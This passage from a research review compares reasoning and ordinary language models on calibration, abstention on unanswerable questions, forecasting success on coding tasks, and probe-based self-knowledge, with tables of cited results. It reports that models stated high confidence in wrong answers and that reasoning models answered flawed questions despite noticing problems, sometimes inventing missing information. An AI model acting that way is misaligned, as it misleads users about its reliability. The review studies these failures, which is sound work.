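R1-Distill's gain in ranking is less certain than its gain in calibration. When Yoon and colleagues resampled the TriviaQA questions five times, R1-Distill's AUROC averaged 0.789 and Qwen2.5's averaged 0.774, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 for each. In another test, they sampled R1-Distill's words with some randomness, as its developers recommend, instead of always taking the most likely one. Its calibration was still better than Qwen2.5's, but its AUROC was slightly lower on both sets of questions.

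The picture changed when the models could state any probability instead of choosing from ten phrases.

| Ordinary → reasoning model | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | 0.195 → 0.184 | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.735 → 0.806 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.103 → 0.080 | 0.217 → 0.306 | 0.782 → 0.832 | 0.702 → 0.784 |
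| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.163 → 0.133 | 0.357 → 0.330 | 0.688 → 0.841 | 0.647 → 0.796 |
| Qwen3, thinking off → on | 0.238 → 0.169 | 0.379 → 0.380 | 0.739 → 0.808 | 0.659 → 0.725 |

AUROC was now 0.05 to 0.15 higher for the reasoning model in all eight comparisons, but on NonambigQA, calibration improved for only one of the four pairs. Yoon and colleagues take this test as further support for their conclusion. It does support their conclusion about ranking, but it also means that the better calibration depends partly on the scale.

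Ordinary models ranked their answers better than reasoning models did in a few of the multiple-choice comparisons. Yoon and colleagues explain that ordinary models tended to report 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the closest one. They call this an unearned advantage. The missing answer is real evidence of a mistake, but it comes from the list of options and wouldn't be available for an open question.

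### The effect of thinking

Qwen3 can answer with or without its long reasoning, so switching that mode on changes how the model works on a question without changing its weights. In a version of the test with verbal phrases only, thinking lowered its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778. Its accuracy rose by less than 3 points. (These figures come from a separate test that the duplicated rows don't affect.)

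Yoon and colleagues also interrupted models after each tenth of their reasoning and asked for an answer and how confident they were in it. The reasoning models' confidence mostly became more accurate as they reasoned. For GLM-Z1 on TriviaQA, the fitted trend was a rise of about 0.26 in AUROC over the whole chain, while accuracy rose by about 9 points. The ordinary models showed no consistent improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had done any reasoning.

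To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, the researchers edited R1-Distill's chains of thought and had the model answer again from the edited text. GPT-4.1 made the harder edits. One removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", and another removed every alternative and change of mind, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer.

| Reasoning before the answer | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
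|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.195 | 0.782 | 0.749 |
| No explicit assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 | 0.763 | 0.718 |
| No expressions of doubt | 0.109 | 0.262 | 0.837 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 | 0.734 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.359 | 0.689 | 0.618 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives and backtracking contribute the most. This seems right for calibration, since ECE without them was about as bad as with no reasoning, but the evidence is weaker for ranking, because the one-sided chains still gave a clearly higher AUROC than no reasoning. Removing expressions of doubt made the model more overconfident but improved its ranking. On TriviaQA, it then gave almost all its answers a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and those at 95% were generally right. Expressions of doubt therefore seem to lower overall confidence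 more than they help to locate errors.

The backtracking result warrants some caution, because deleting every objection from an argument makes its conclusion look more certain. The experiment shows that the model's stated confidence depends on what its chain of thought contains, but not that the model finds its own mistakes by backtracking.

Ordinary models can get much of the benefit without retraining. Yoon and colleagues put three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning into each ordinary model's prompt. On NonambigQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.126, and its AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.715, about the same as GLM-Z1's. Part of this improvement is due to the baseline, a two-step prompt that suited GLM-4 badly. With the main prompt and no examples, its ECE was 0.246 and its AUROC 0.643. Qwen2.5's AUROC on NonambigQA was lower with the examples (0.696) than with the main prompt (0.720). Most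 of the other gains remain when the main prompt is the baseline.

More thinking isn't always better, though. Making the reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" at the end of their chains didn't reliably improve calibration.

Yoon and colleagues also compared models of several sizes on NonambigQA and found that the reasoning models' advantage in Brier score grew with size. They expect thinking to help more as models improve. But the comparison uses one dataset and measures only the gap between reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts, so a wider gap doesn't mean that the large reasoning models were well calibrated.

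### Better than their siblings, but still overconfident

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four commercial reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini) on five question sets, from school science to SimpleQA. The models often stated a confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. This doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues, because the study didn't test the models' non-reasoning counterparts, which could be even more overconfident.

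Calibration error fell as accuracy rose across the five sets. The correlation was −0.69 for Claude and stronger for the others, reaching −1 for Gemini, though the exact values are unreliable with only five points per model. Nearly constant confidence would produce this pattern.

Mei and colleagues then varied how long Claude and o3-mini could reason. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5 points. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen by about 5 points. On SimpleQA, extra reasoning hardly improved accuracy, and ECE rose.

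The researchers also separately examined the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. ECE on these questions equals the model's average confidence in its wrong answers, which rose with longer reasoning by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. However, confidence in right answers may have risen just as much, which would leave the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged. The paper doesn't report AUROC, which measures how well that ranking separates right answers from wrong ones.

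Some models became better calibrated when a fresh copy of the model read the original reasoning and gave a new confidence in the original answer. A neutral request slightly worsened calibration on average, while a request to look for flaws mostly improved it. The gains were largest for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini on SimpleQA. Claude instead became more overconfident, and the share of its ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. A model told to find flaws may lower its confidence in every answer, which would help an overconfident model even if it found no real errors. Reporting AUROC would have helped test this, because it measures whether confidence is higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

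Other comparisons have found smaller advantages for reasoning models. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports only minor differences between reasoning and instruction-tuned models on three sets of short questions, including TriviaQA, and suggests this is because such questions need little reasoning. That explanation doesn't fit the gains Yoon and colleagues found on trivia, so the choice of models and prompts probably matters. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found no relation between stated confidence and accuracy in instruction-tuned models on scientific questions, and a slight improvement in reasoning models, mainly OpenAI's gpt-oss.

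Even after reasoning, a model's stated confidence also doesn't seem to reflect all the information it has about whether its answer is right. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a probe on reasoning models' activations at the start of the answer was well calibrated on factual questions, while the models' stated confidence was too high. Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.178 on one group of questions and 0.542 on less familiar ones. The paper also cites evidence that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer far better than it predicts whether the answer is right. If so, stated confidence may partly reflect the model's decision to commit to an answer.

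### Questions that have no answer

The strongest evidence against reasoning training comes from tests in which a model should decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others leave out essential information. For example, one asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight.

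Some questions can't be answered by anyone, however capable. Others, such as who won a particular award in 2018, have an answer that a given model may or may not know. Capability self-assessment is mostly about the second kind. Recognizing the first kind takes careful reading and a willingness to object, so a model could be good at one and bad at the other. The benchmark's questions about recent events come closest to testing self-assessment, because their answers changed after the models' training data ended. Models that were more accurate elsewhere tended to abstain less on these questions.

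The main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model refuses, hedges or points out the problem. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. The table shows the averages for reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts, and for the successive training stages of Tülu 3, an open project that released the models from each stage.

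| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |
| Tülu 3 8B: base model | 42% | 44% |
| Tülu 3 8B: after instruction tuning | 65% | 43% |
| Tülu 3 8B: after DPO | 74% | 53% |
| Tülu 3 8B: after RLVR | 75% | 51% |
| Tülu 3 70B: base model | 50% | 49% |
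| Tülu 3 70B: after instruction tuning | 70% | 57% |
| Tülu 3 70B: after DPO | 79% | 67% |
| Tülu 3 70B: after RLVR | 79% | 66% |

The two reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 20 and 28 percentage points. Kirichenko and colleagues report the average drop as 24%, meaning 24 percentage points.

In Tülu 3, by contrast, the RLVR stage lowered abstention recall by only 2 points in the small model and 1 in the large one. These drops are much smaller than the others, though Kirichenko and colleagues call them a surprising degradation, and both models still abstained more than they had before any of the later training. The Tülu training data included examples from one of the benchmark's sources, which may have helped. The models with the large drops learned to reason mostly by imitating solutions written by another model, so these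 results don't show that reinforcement learning caused the drops. OpenAI's o1, a commercial reasoning model, had a recall of 66%, only slightly below GPT-4o's 69%.

Recall could also fall because a model becomes less likely to decline when it detects a problem, rather than less able to detect one. There are signs of this. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. A system prompt that described when to decline raised recall in both reasoning and ordinary models, with little loss of precision.

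Size made almost no difference to the ordinary models. Llama 3.1's recall was 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. Later work on reasoning models found that size helped slightly more. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models on altered competition mathematics problems, with a prompt that allowed "I don't know". Correct abstention rose from 21% to 37% between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of R1-Distill-Qwen, and from 47% to 54% between the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. On easier word problems, both gains were about 2 percentage points. Model family mattered more than size, since Qwen3-8B did better than the larger R1-Distill model on both sets. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also found no steady gain with size, and the stronger reasoning models it tested weren't consistently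 better at handling unanswerable questions.

Liu and colleagues argue that the models know the questions are flawed and answer anyway. When the researchers stopped the reasoning at intermediate points, many of the models that eventually failed could correctly answer "I don't know" at one of those points. By the end of the reasoning, a probe on the activations could also separate answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy in most models. The researchers also asked the models to explain why a problem was unanswerable, but this evidence is weaker. The request reveals that the problem is unanswerable, so a good explanation doesn't show that the model had already noticed.

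### The length of the reasoning

Giving s1.1 a larger reasoning budget improved its accuracy, but its abstention did not change on one set of mathematics questions and got worse on another. Raising o1's reasoning effort had no consistent effect.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions from six model families, using a prompt that warned that information might be missing. The instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning models showed the opposite pattern. Part of this difference could come from reasoning models answering more questions correctly, so it may overstate any loss in abstention.

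The reasoning models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. On average, they identified the missing information within the first quarter of the reasoning chain, then kept writing. In a small experiment, people spent about the same time on both kinds of question. Further reinforcement learning with a reward for correctly abstaining raised the models' recall by roughly 15 to 18 points. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to make a model answer every question, as long as the model can earn a reward for declining.

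### Why the results differ

The results conflict largely because the studies compared different models. The RLVR experiments compared a model with itself before that training. Yoon and colleagues compared finished reasoning models with finished chat models, which had been through their developers' later training and were already overconfident. RLVR could make a model more confident than it was before and still leave it less confident than the chat model.

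Comparing two of the models Yoon and colleagues tested may come close to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning. OR1-Preview appears to be R1-Distill after further reinforcement learning, although their paper doesn't say so. OR1-Preview had a slightly higher AUROC than R1-Distill on TriviaQA (0.795 against 0.782) and NonambigQA (0.759 against 0.749), but its ECE was slightly worse on both (0.052 against 0.042 on TriviaQA, and 0.219 against 0.195 on NonambigQA). These differences are about as large as the variation between resampled sets of questions. If OR1-Preview was trained from R1-Distill, the further reinforcement learning had little effect on how well a model that already reasoned at length judged its answers.

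R1-Distill learned by imitating the text of a stronger reasoning model, including its hesitations and changes of mind. This training rewards a model for matching the text, so it can preserve expressions of doubt that a reward for correct answers would ignore. But distillation can also reduce abstention, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B had one of the largest drops. A model could learn from the same examples both to write "maybe" in its reasoning and to finish every problem with an answer.

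The thinking itself probably accounts for most of reasoning models' advantage in stated confidence. Without reasoning, R1-Distill had worse ECE and AUROC than Qwen2.5 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so the changed weights alone brought no visible benefit. The model that Damani and colleagues trained also became better calibrated on unfamiliar tasks when prompted to analyse its uncertainty first. The finding that reasoning harms base models' calibration is about confidence measured by agreement among sampled answers, not by a number the model writes after reasoning.

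Reasoning models may therefore be better at rating their confidence in an answer but worse at abstaining. None of the abstention studies asked the models to rate their confidence in the answers they gave to unanswerable questions. If the models gave those answers low ratings, users could filter many of them out, and the drop in abstention would matter much less.

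## Do reasoning models know before they start whether they will succeed?

A reasoning model asked "Can you solve this?" may solve a short problem in its chain of thought before it replies. It is then reporting confidence in an answer it already has, so the reply may be more accurate than a forecast made before attempting the problem.

This doesn't matter in practice if a wrong answer only does harm once someone acts on it, because the model can safely work through the problem before deciding whether to submit anything. But a forecast made this way takes about as much computation as the attempt, so it can't save the model from working on a hopeless problem. The model also can't make such a forecast for long tasks or for tasks where each step has consequences, such as changing files on a server.

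### Solving the problem while forecasting

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models yes-or-no questions about whether they could answer items from six benchmarks. For each item, they compared the models in pairs, noting whether one was more confident (it said "yes" and the other said "no") and whether one did better. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, measures how well these two differences agree. It is positive if the more confident model tends to do better, and 0 if there is no relation.

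The average τ was small, at 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics, partly because the models' confidence mostly followed a shared scale of difficulty. On five of the six benchmarks, the relation disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy. The exception was MATH, a set of competition problems, where the average was 0.072. There the relation held even between models with similar accuracy, so some models' confidence seemed to partly reflect their own mathematical ability.

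When Moran and Whiting separated the pairs by training, nearly all of this relation came from pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, which had a median τ of 0.129. Pairs of two reasoning models, or of two non-reasoning models, showed no significant relation. The prompt asked for a brief explanation before the "yes" or "no", and the reasoning models often used that explanation to solve the problem. Moran and Whiting identified these cases with a simple detector that flags replies with at least three of five features: phrases such as "which gives", mathematical notation, words such as "substitute" or "simplify", numbered steps, and more than 120 words. They adjusted the detector by reading samples, so its counts are approximate.

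The visible solving supports their explanation better than the pattern among the pairs does. Two reasoning models that both solve most of the problems will rarely differ in either confidence or success, which leaves few differences for calculating τ. And if both models did try every problem, the one that succeeded should still be more confident than the one that got stuck. Removing the flagged replies and checking whether the relation remains would be a more direct test.

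### Ways to prevent it

Researchers have several ways to keep a model from solving the problem while it forecasts, but each has a cost.

| Method | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Switch off hidden reasoning | The forecast comes from a model working in an unusual way, without the thinking it normally relies on |
| Tell the model not to solve the problem, and limit the length of its reply | The model may ignore the instruction, and a tight limit also prevents useful thought about the task |
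| Use tasks too long to solve in a chain of thought | Each attempt is slow and expensive, so there are fewer tasks, and their automatic tests may be faulty |
| Read the model's activations before it writes anything | It requires access to the model's internals and a trained predictor, and doesn't show what the model would say if asked |

Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning in their first two experiments. In the second, they also asked each model for its chance of succeeding in a single attempt without a chain of thought. A reasoning model's forecast in that experiment is therefore about a weaker version of the model than the one people use.

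### Forecasts during long coding tasks

For their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues chose tasks that a model can't finish in its hidden reasoning. They used 499 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, leaving one out because of a technical fault. The problems come from real software projects, and each has tests that check whether the model's changes to the code fix it. The model could make up to 70 tool calls (commands it runs on the computer) and rarely needed more. After each call, it estimated the chance that it would eventually succeed, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work. In the prompt, they told the model that it would be evaluated on the accuracy of these estimates, not on whether it fixed the problem.

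The model gave its first estimate after its first tool call, so the estimate wasn't strictly made before starting. But that single command probably showed it little more than some of the code.

Barkan and colleagues tested ten configurations, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, and all ten were overconfident. Four used hidden reasoning (o1, GPT-5.1 at medium effort, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, each allowed 4,096 tokens). The paper shows the sizes of the changes only in charts, so the table gives only their direction.

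| Model | Overconfidence during the task | AUROC after submission, compared with the first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Fell substantially | Significantly higher |
| GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 without reasoning | No substantial fall | Significantly higher |
| GPT-5.1 with reasoning | No substantial fall | Not significantly higher |
| Claude Sonnet models | Rose | Not significantly higher |

The reasoning models' overconfidence and AUROC were about the same as the other models' or worse, although Barkan and colleagues had expected reasoning training to encourage calibrated confidence. GPT-4o, which performed worst of the ten models on the tasks, was the only one to become much less overconfident as it worked.

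Small differences could still have gone unnoticed, because with 499 tasks and an AUROC of about 0.65, the margin of error is roughly 0.05 in either direction. The comparison is also better evidence about thinking than about training, because one of the "non-reasoning" entries is GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched off, which had the same training as GPT-5.1 with reasoning on. Comparing the two suggests that thinking between steps didn't help GPT-5.1 update its estimates, but it can't show what effect the training had.

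The Claude Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the tasks and later fell below its starting point. It rose because the models quickly became more confident on tasks they would eventually solve, and fell as their confidence slowly increased on tasks they would fail too. For example, a model might be 95% confident on its future successes within ten calls, but only 75% confident on its future failures. If its confidence on the failures also reaches 95% by the fortieth call, its estimates no longer separate the two groups.

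One possible explanation is that the models treated progress as evidence of success. An agent that has found the relevant file, edited it and run some checks has made progress even if its fix is wrong. Several Sonnet models ranked the tasks significantly better after submitting their work, when they had to judge whether their edits had resolved the problem. Earlier, they had to predict whether they would succeed with their remaining calls, so some of the late decline may come from how they answered that question.

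### The effect of flawed tests

An automatic test can reject a correct fix, for instance by requiring a function name that the task never mentions. The study then counts a success as a failure, and a model that was rightly confident looks overconfident.

Flawed tests are a serious problem for SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

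Suppose a model forecasts an 80% chance of success on average and passes the tests on 300 of the 500 problems, or 60%. It appears overconfident by 20 percentage points. If it also wrote correct fixes for half of the 82 flawed problems and the tests rejected them, its real success rate is 68% and its overconfidence is 12 points. If it wrote correct fixes for all 82, its overconfidence is about 4 points.

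Flawed tests also lower AUROC. Let $A$ be the AUROC that perfect tests would give, and let $m$ be the share of recorded failures that were really successes. If the model's forecasts for the wrongly rejected fixes look like its forecasts for other successes, then

$$\text{measured AUROC} = (1-m)\,A + \tfrac{1}{2}\,m,$$

because comparing one real success with another is a coin toss. In the example with 41 wrongly rejected fixes, $m$ is 41 out of 200. A true AUROC of 0.75 would then appear as 0.70.

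These flaws can't explain why the Sonnet models' average confidence rose during the tasks, since the tests and outcomes were the same at every step. But the rise may have been more justified than it looked, because Sonnet may have correctly fixed some of the problems on which it gained confidence and was then marked as failing. The flaws probably lower stronger models' scores more, since those models write more correct fixes that the tests can wrongly reject. This could hide some improvement in newer or reasoning models, and rescoring the experiment without the flawed problems would show how much.

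The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model may be confident because it recognizes a problem, so its forecast could be accurate without reflecting much knowledge of its general ability.

### Signals before the first word

A model asked to forecast whether it will solve a problem can start solving it while forecasting. Probes avoid this by reading the model's activations before it writes anything. In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers as probes on four open reasoning models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The classifiers used the activations at the last token of the question to predict whether the eventual answer would be right.

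They pooled several mathematics benchmarks, chose equal numbers of solved and unsolved problems, and kept 20% for testing. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models and two kinds of classifier.

| Problems | Accuracy of the prediction |
|---|---|
| Pooled mathematics benchmarks | 97–99% |
| Humanity's Last Exam only | 89–96% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) only | 70–89% |
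| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77–94% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 81–94% |

The results within a single benchmark are a stricter test than the pooled result, because a classifier can do well on a mixture by telling easy sets from hard ones. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues trained other classifiers on which benchmark a problem came from, or on visible features such as its length and notation density. These reached only 56% to 72%, so the activations carry more information than these cues. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even the lower results on GSM8K may partly reflect how hard each problem is for any model. The GPQA figures are much less certain than the others. They are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a test set of only 16 questions.

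The classifiers seem to detect how much work a problem requires. Among the problems the models solved, those closest to the boundary between predicted success and predicted failure took 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as those further away.

The models made little use of this information themselves. Zhang and colleagues told them in a system prompt that some problems might be beyond them and that they should admit when they couldn't fully solve one. The models didn't abstain on any of the problems they went on to get wrong. When the classifier decided whether to stop, it stopped 97% to 99% of the failed attempts and at most 4% of those that would have succeeded.

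Zhang and colleagues describe this as enabling the models to recognize problems beyond their capability, but the prediction comes from the classifier rather than the model's own judgement. When the classifier predicts failure, the software starts the reply with a statement that the question is "beyond my capability boundary", and the model continues from there. The system prompt wasn't a good test of forecasting either, because it didn't include a request for a probability. A model trained to attempt every problem might give an informative forecast when asked for one and still never abstain.

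Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict failure from the first 2% of the written reasoning, by comparing how often confident and uncertain phrases appeared. On programming problems, their predictions were right at least 97% of the time. But the first 2% can't be identified until the reasoning is finished, and it is a longer passage when the full reasoning is longer. If failed attempts tend to run longer, the length of the passage could itself reveal the outcome. A test on the first 200 tokens of every attempt would avoid this.

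The study includes only reasoning models, so it doesn't show that reasoning training created or strengthened the signal. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found similar signals in non-reasoning models, although those signals barely transferred from trivia to GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on mathematics.

### The same problems before and after solving

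Kale's comparison of seven models most directly measures how much a model's estimate of its chances improves after it answers. For the forecast, Kale instructed each model "DO NOT solve the problem" and asked it to think briefly about the number of steps and how it might fail. Kale limited the five open models to 32 tokens for stating their confidence, too few to work out a solution. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran with their default settings, so it is less clear whether they did any hidden work on the problem.

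AUROC usually rose slightly after the attempt, and calibration error (ECE) fell in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and subject.

| Models | Subject | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Factual recall | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.57 → 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.68 → 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.38 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Factual recall | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.66 → 0.70 |
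| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.34 → 0.27 | 0.77 → 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.19 → 0.11 | 0.50 → 0.79 |
| Five open models, average | Factual recall | 0.33 → 0.27 | 0.61 → 0.66 |
| Five open models, average | Logic | 0.38 → 0.35 | 0.55 → 0.59 |
| Five open models, average | Mathematics | 0.33 → 0.29 | 0.59 → 0.62 |

Success rates can't explain these changes because both ratings refer to the same attempts, so the fall in ECE must come from the ratings themselves. But the prompts were different, and the one used after the attempt didn't ask the model to consider how it might fail.

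Claude's mathematics result suggests that it mostly followed the instruction not to solve the problems. If it had solved them in its hidden reasoning, its forecasts should have been nearly as informative as its later ratings, but they were at chance. GPT-5.4's forecasts were almost as good as its ratings after the attempt. Its scores alone don't show whether it was better at forecasting or did some of the mathematics first.

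Kale's results differ from some others. Xu and colleagues found that three older models had much larger calibration errors after answering expert-level questions than before. The Sonnet models in the SWE-bench experiment also became more overconfident as they worked. One possible reason for the difference is task length, since a finished answer to a short problem may be easier to check than a long series of edits. The studies also used different models and prompts, which could also explain it.

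In the five open models, the best probes on activations from before the attempt predicted success slightly better than the models' stated confidence after answering. The probes had average AUROCs of 0.70 on factual recall, 0.63 on logic and 0.63 on mathematics, compared with 0.66, 0.59 and 0.62 for stated confidence. Waiting for an answer also took 2.3 to 2.5 times as much computation as a forecast made before the attempt. Probes on activations from after the attempt did better still, at 0.76, 0.72 and 0.67, so answering produced new information about success.

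### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tests whether reasoning training improves forecasts. Moran and Whiting suggest that rewarding only correct answers may have suppressed this self-knowledge. That is plausible, but they compared finished models from different companies rather than the same model before and after training.

The missing experiment would compare the same model just before and just after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Both versions would forecast their success on the same tasks, without room to solve them first, and then attempt each task several times. Probes on both versions' activations would show whether the training changed the information available to the model or only its stated forecasts. The forecasting prompt would also have to include the limit on reasoning tokens, because a reasoning model can fail a problem with 2,000 tokens and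 solve it with 20,000.

The evidence so far suggests that thinking helps models mainly when they judge finished answers to short questions. On long coding tasks, the reasoning models showed no advantage even after doing the work, though flawed tests may have hidden a modest one. It is not yet known how reasoning training affects forecasts made before a model starts a task. It could make them worse for a while if the model's success rate changes faster than its estimate of that rate, as happened when Fu and colleagues taught models new facts.

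## Do models assess themselves, or only the difficulty of the task?

A model can forecast its success fairly well without any information about its own abilities. If it can identify the questions that most models get wrong, it can forecast a low chance of success on them and reach an AUROC well above chance. To test whether its forecasts also reflect abilities specific to it, researchers need to compare it with another model and check whether the model that is more confident on a question is also more likely to answer it correctly.

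In this invented example, two models answer 40 questions. Model A is good at chemistry and model B at history, and each answers half the questions correctly. Their forecasts of whether they will answer correctly depend only on how hard a question looks, but A forecasts "yes" more often.

| Questions | A succeeds | B succeeds | A's forecast | B's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 easy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
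| 10 on chemistry | yes | no | yes | no |
| 10 on history | no | yes | yes | no |
| 10 very hard | no | no | no | no |

Both models have an AUROC of 0.75. But A is more confident than B on 20 questions, and it does better than B on ten of them and worse on the other ten, so the difference in confidence does not predict which model will succeed. If A had answered "yes" only to the easy and chemistry questions, and B only to the easy and history questions, every difference in confidence would have matched a difference in success.

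### A shared scale of difficulty

To look for such matches, Moran and Whiting first measured how similar the yes-or-no forecasts of their 20 models were. An ordinary correlation is misleading here because it drops when one model answers "yes" more often than another. In the table, the two models' forecasts are consistent with the same ranking of the questions and differ only in how many questions get a "yes", but their correlation is only 0.33.

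A tetrachoric correlation avoids this problem. It assumes each model has an unseen confidence score for every question and answers "yes" when the score passes the model's own threshold. It estimates how strongly the two models' scores correlate from how often both answer "yes", only one does, or neither does. In the example, the correlation is 1 because B never answers "yes" where A answers "no".

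Factor analysis then looks for a few underlying scales, called factors, that could explain the correlations among the models. If every model ranked the questions identically, a single factor would account for all the variation. The table shows how much of the variation the two largest factors accounted for.

| Benchmark | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 55% | 29% |
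| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 48% | 17% |
| LegalBench (contract clauses) | 36% | 31% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 37% | 18% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 25% | 12% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 36% | 21% |

Moran and Whiting conclude that on the first three benchmarks, the models mostly share one scale of difficulty and differ mainly in their thresholds. This conclusion fits the SQuAD and MMLU-Pro results reasonably well, but on LegalBench the second factor is almost as large as the first. Moran and Whiting argue that models which give nearly the same answer every time add noise that inflates the second factor. They treat the mathematics and programming results as exploratory because those forecasts don't fit the method's assumption that the unseen scores follow a bell curve.

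The models' average confidence had little to do with their accuracy, so their thresholds for answering "yes" seem to reflect little self-knowledge. If they did reflect it, stronger models would have answered "yes" more often. Models that often answered "yes" on one benchmark also tended to do so on others, so a model's threshold seems to be partly a general bias toward answering "yes" or "no".

Sharing a confidence scale isn't necessarily a fault, since the models also tended to succeed on the same questions. On SQuAD, one factor accounted for about 68% of the variation in success. The main confidence factor correlated with this success factor at 0.59 across all questions, but at only 0.23 once Moran and Whiting removed the questions that nearly all the models got right or nearly all got wrong. They suggest that confidence follows superficial signs of difficulty. However, removing the easiest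 and hardest questions narrows the range of difficulty, which would lower the correlation even if the models judged difficulty well.

### Do differences in confidence match differences in success?

Pairwise calibration applies the comparison in the invented example to every pair of models. Kendall's τ is 0 for the forecasts in the table and 1 for the alternative forecasts, where each model correctly identifies the subject it is good at. In the real data, τ averaged close to zero, and outside MATH any correlation disappeared among models of similar accuracy.

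The comparison has to control for accuracy because a stronger model can produce a high τ without private knowledge. If A knew both chemistry and history and B knew neither, the forecasts in the table would give a τ of 1, even though they depend only on difficulty.

Moran and Whiting also compared a model's own forecasts with the average forecast of all the models. They sampled 20 forecasts per question, with some randomness, from one or two models per benchmark and used the share of "yes" answers. The group's average predicted the model's success better than its own forecasts did in six of seven cases, and the seventh was almost a tie. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.75 with the group's average and 0.62 with its own forecasts. This supports the shared-difficulty explanation, but averaging over many models also cancels out some of their individual errors, so a comparison with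 one other model at a time would have been fairer.

The study could have missed some private knowledge. In the comparison between models, each model gave a single yes-or-no answer at temperature zero, so it always chose its most likely reply. A model that is 55% confident and one that is 95% confident would both answer "yes". Moran and Whiting also used only one wording of the question per benchmark, and that wording was partly about missing information. For MMLU-Pro, the models had to say whether they could answer without seeing the options. The SQuAD questions came from a reading test, and some may make little sense without the original passage, a problem any model could notice.

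Strong models also fail on many of the same questions, which leaves few where private knowledge could show. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, each of two models solves 100 that the other fails, and each is more confident than the other on 50 of the 1,000. They differ in both confidence and success on 30 questions, and the more confident model succeeds on 20 of those. This signal would be useful, but τ would be only about 0.07. An average over all 190 possible pairs could reveal an effect this small, but far fewer pairs have similar accuracy. The results therefore make a large private signal in stated forecasts unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

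### Two models with different training data

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate self-knowledge from difficulty using their trained P(IK) heads. They took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining text. The first (the "curated" model here) was pretrained on four passes through a high-quality dataset. The second (the "web" model) was pretrained on one pass through that dataset, along with a larger, lower-quality collection of web pages. Each model's head was trained on that model's own results on trivia questions.

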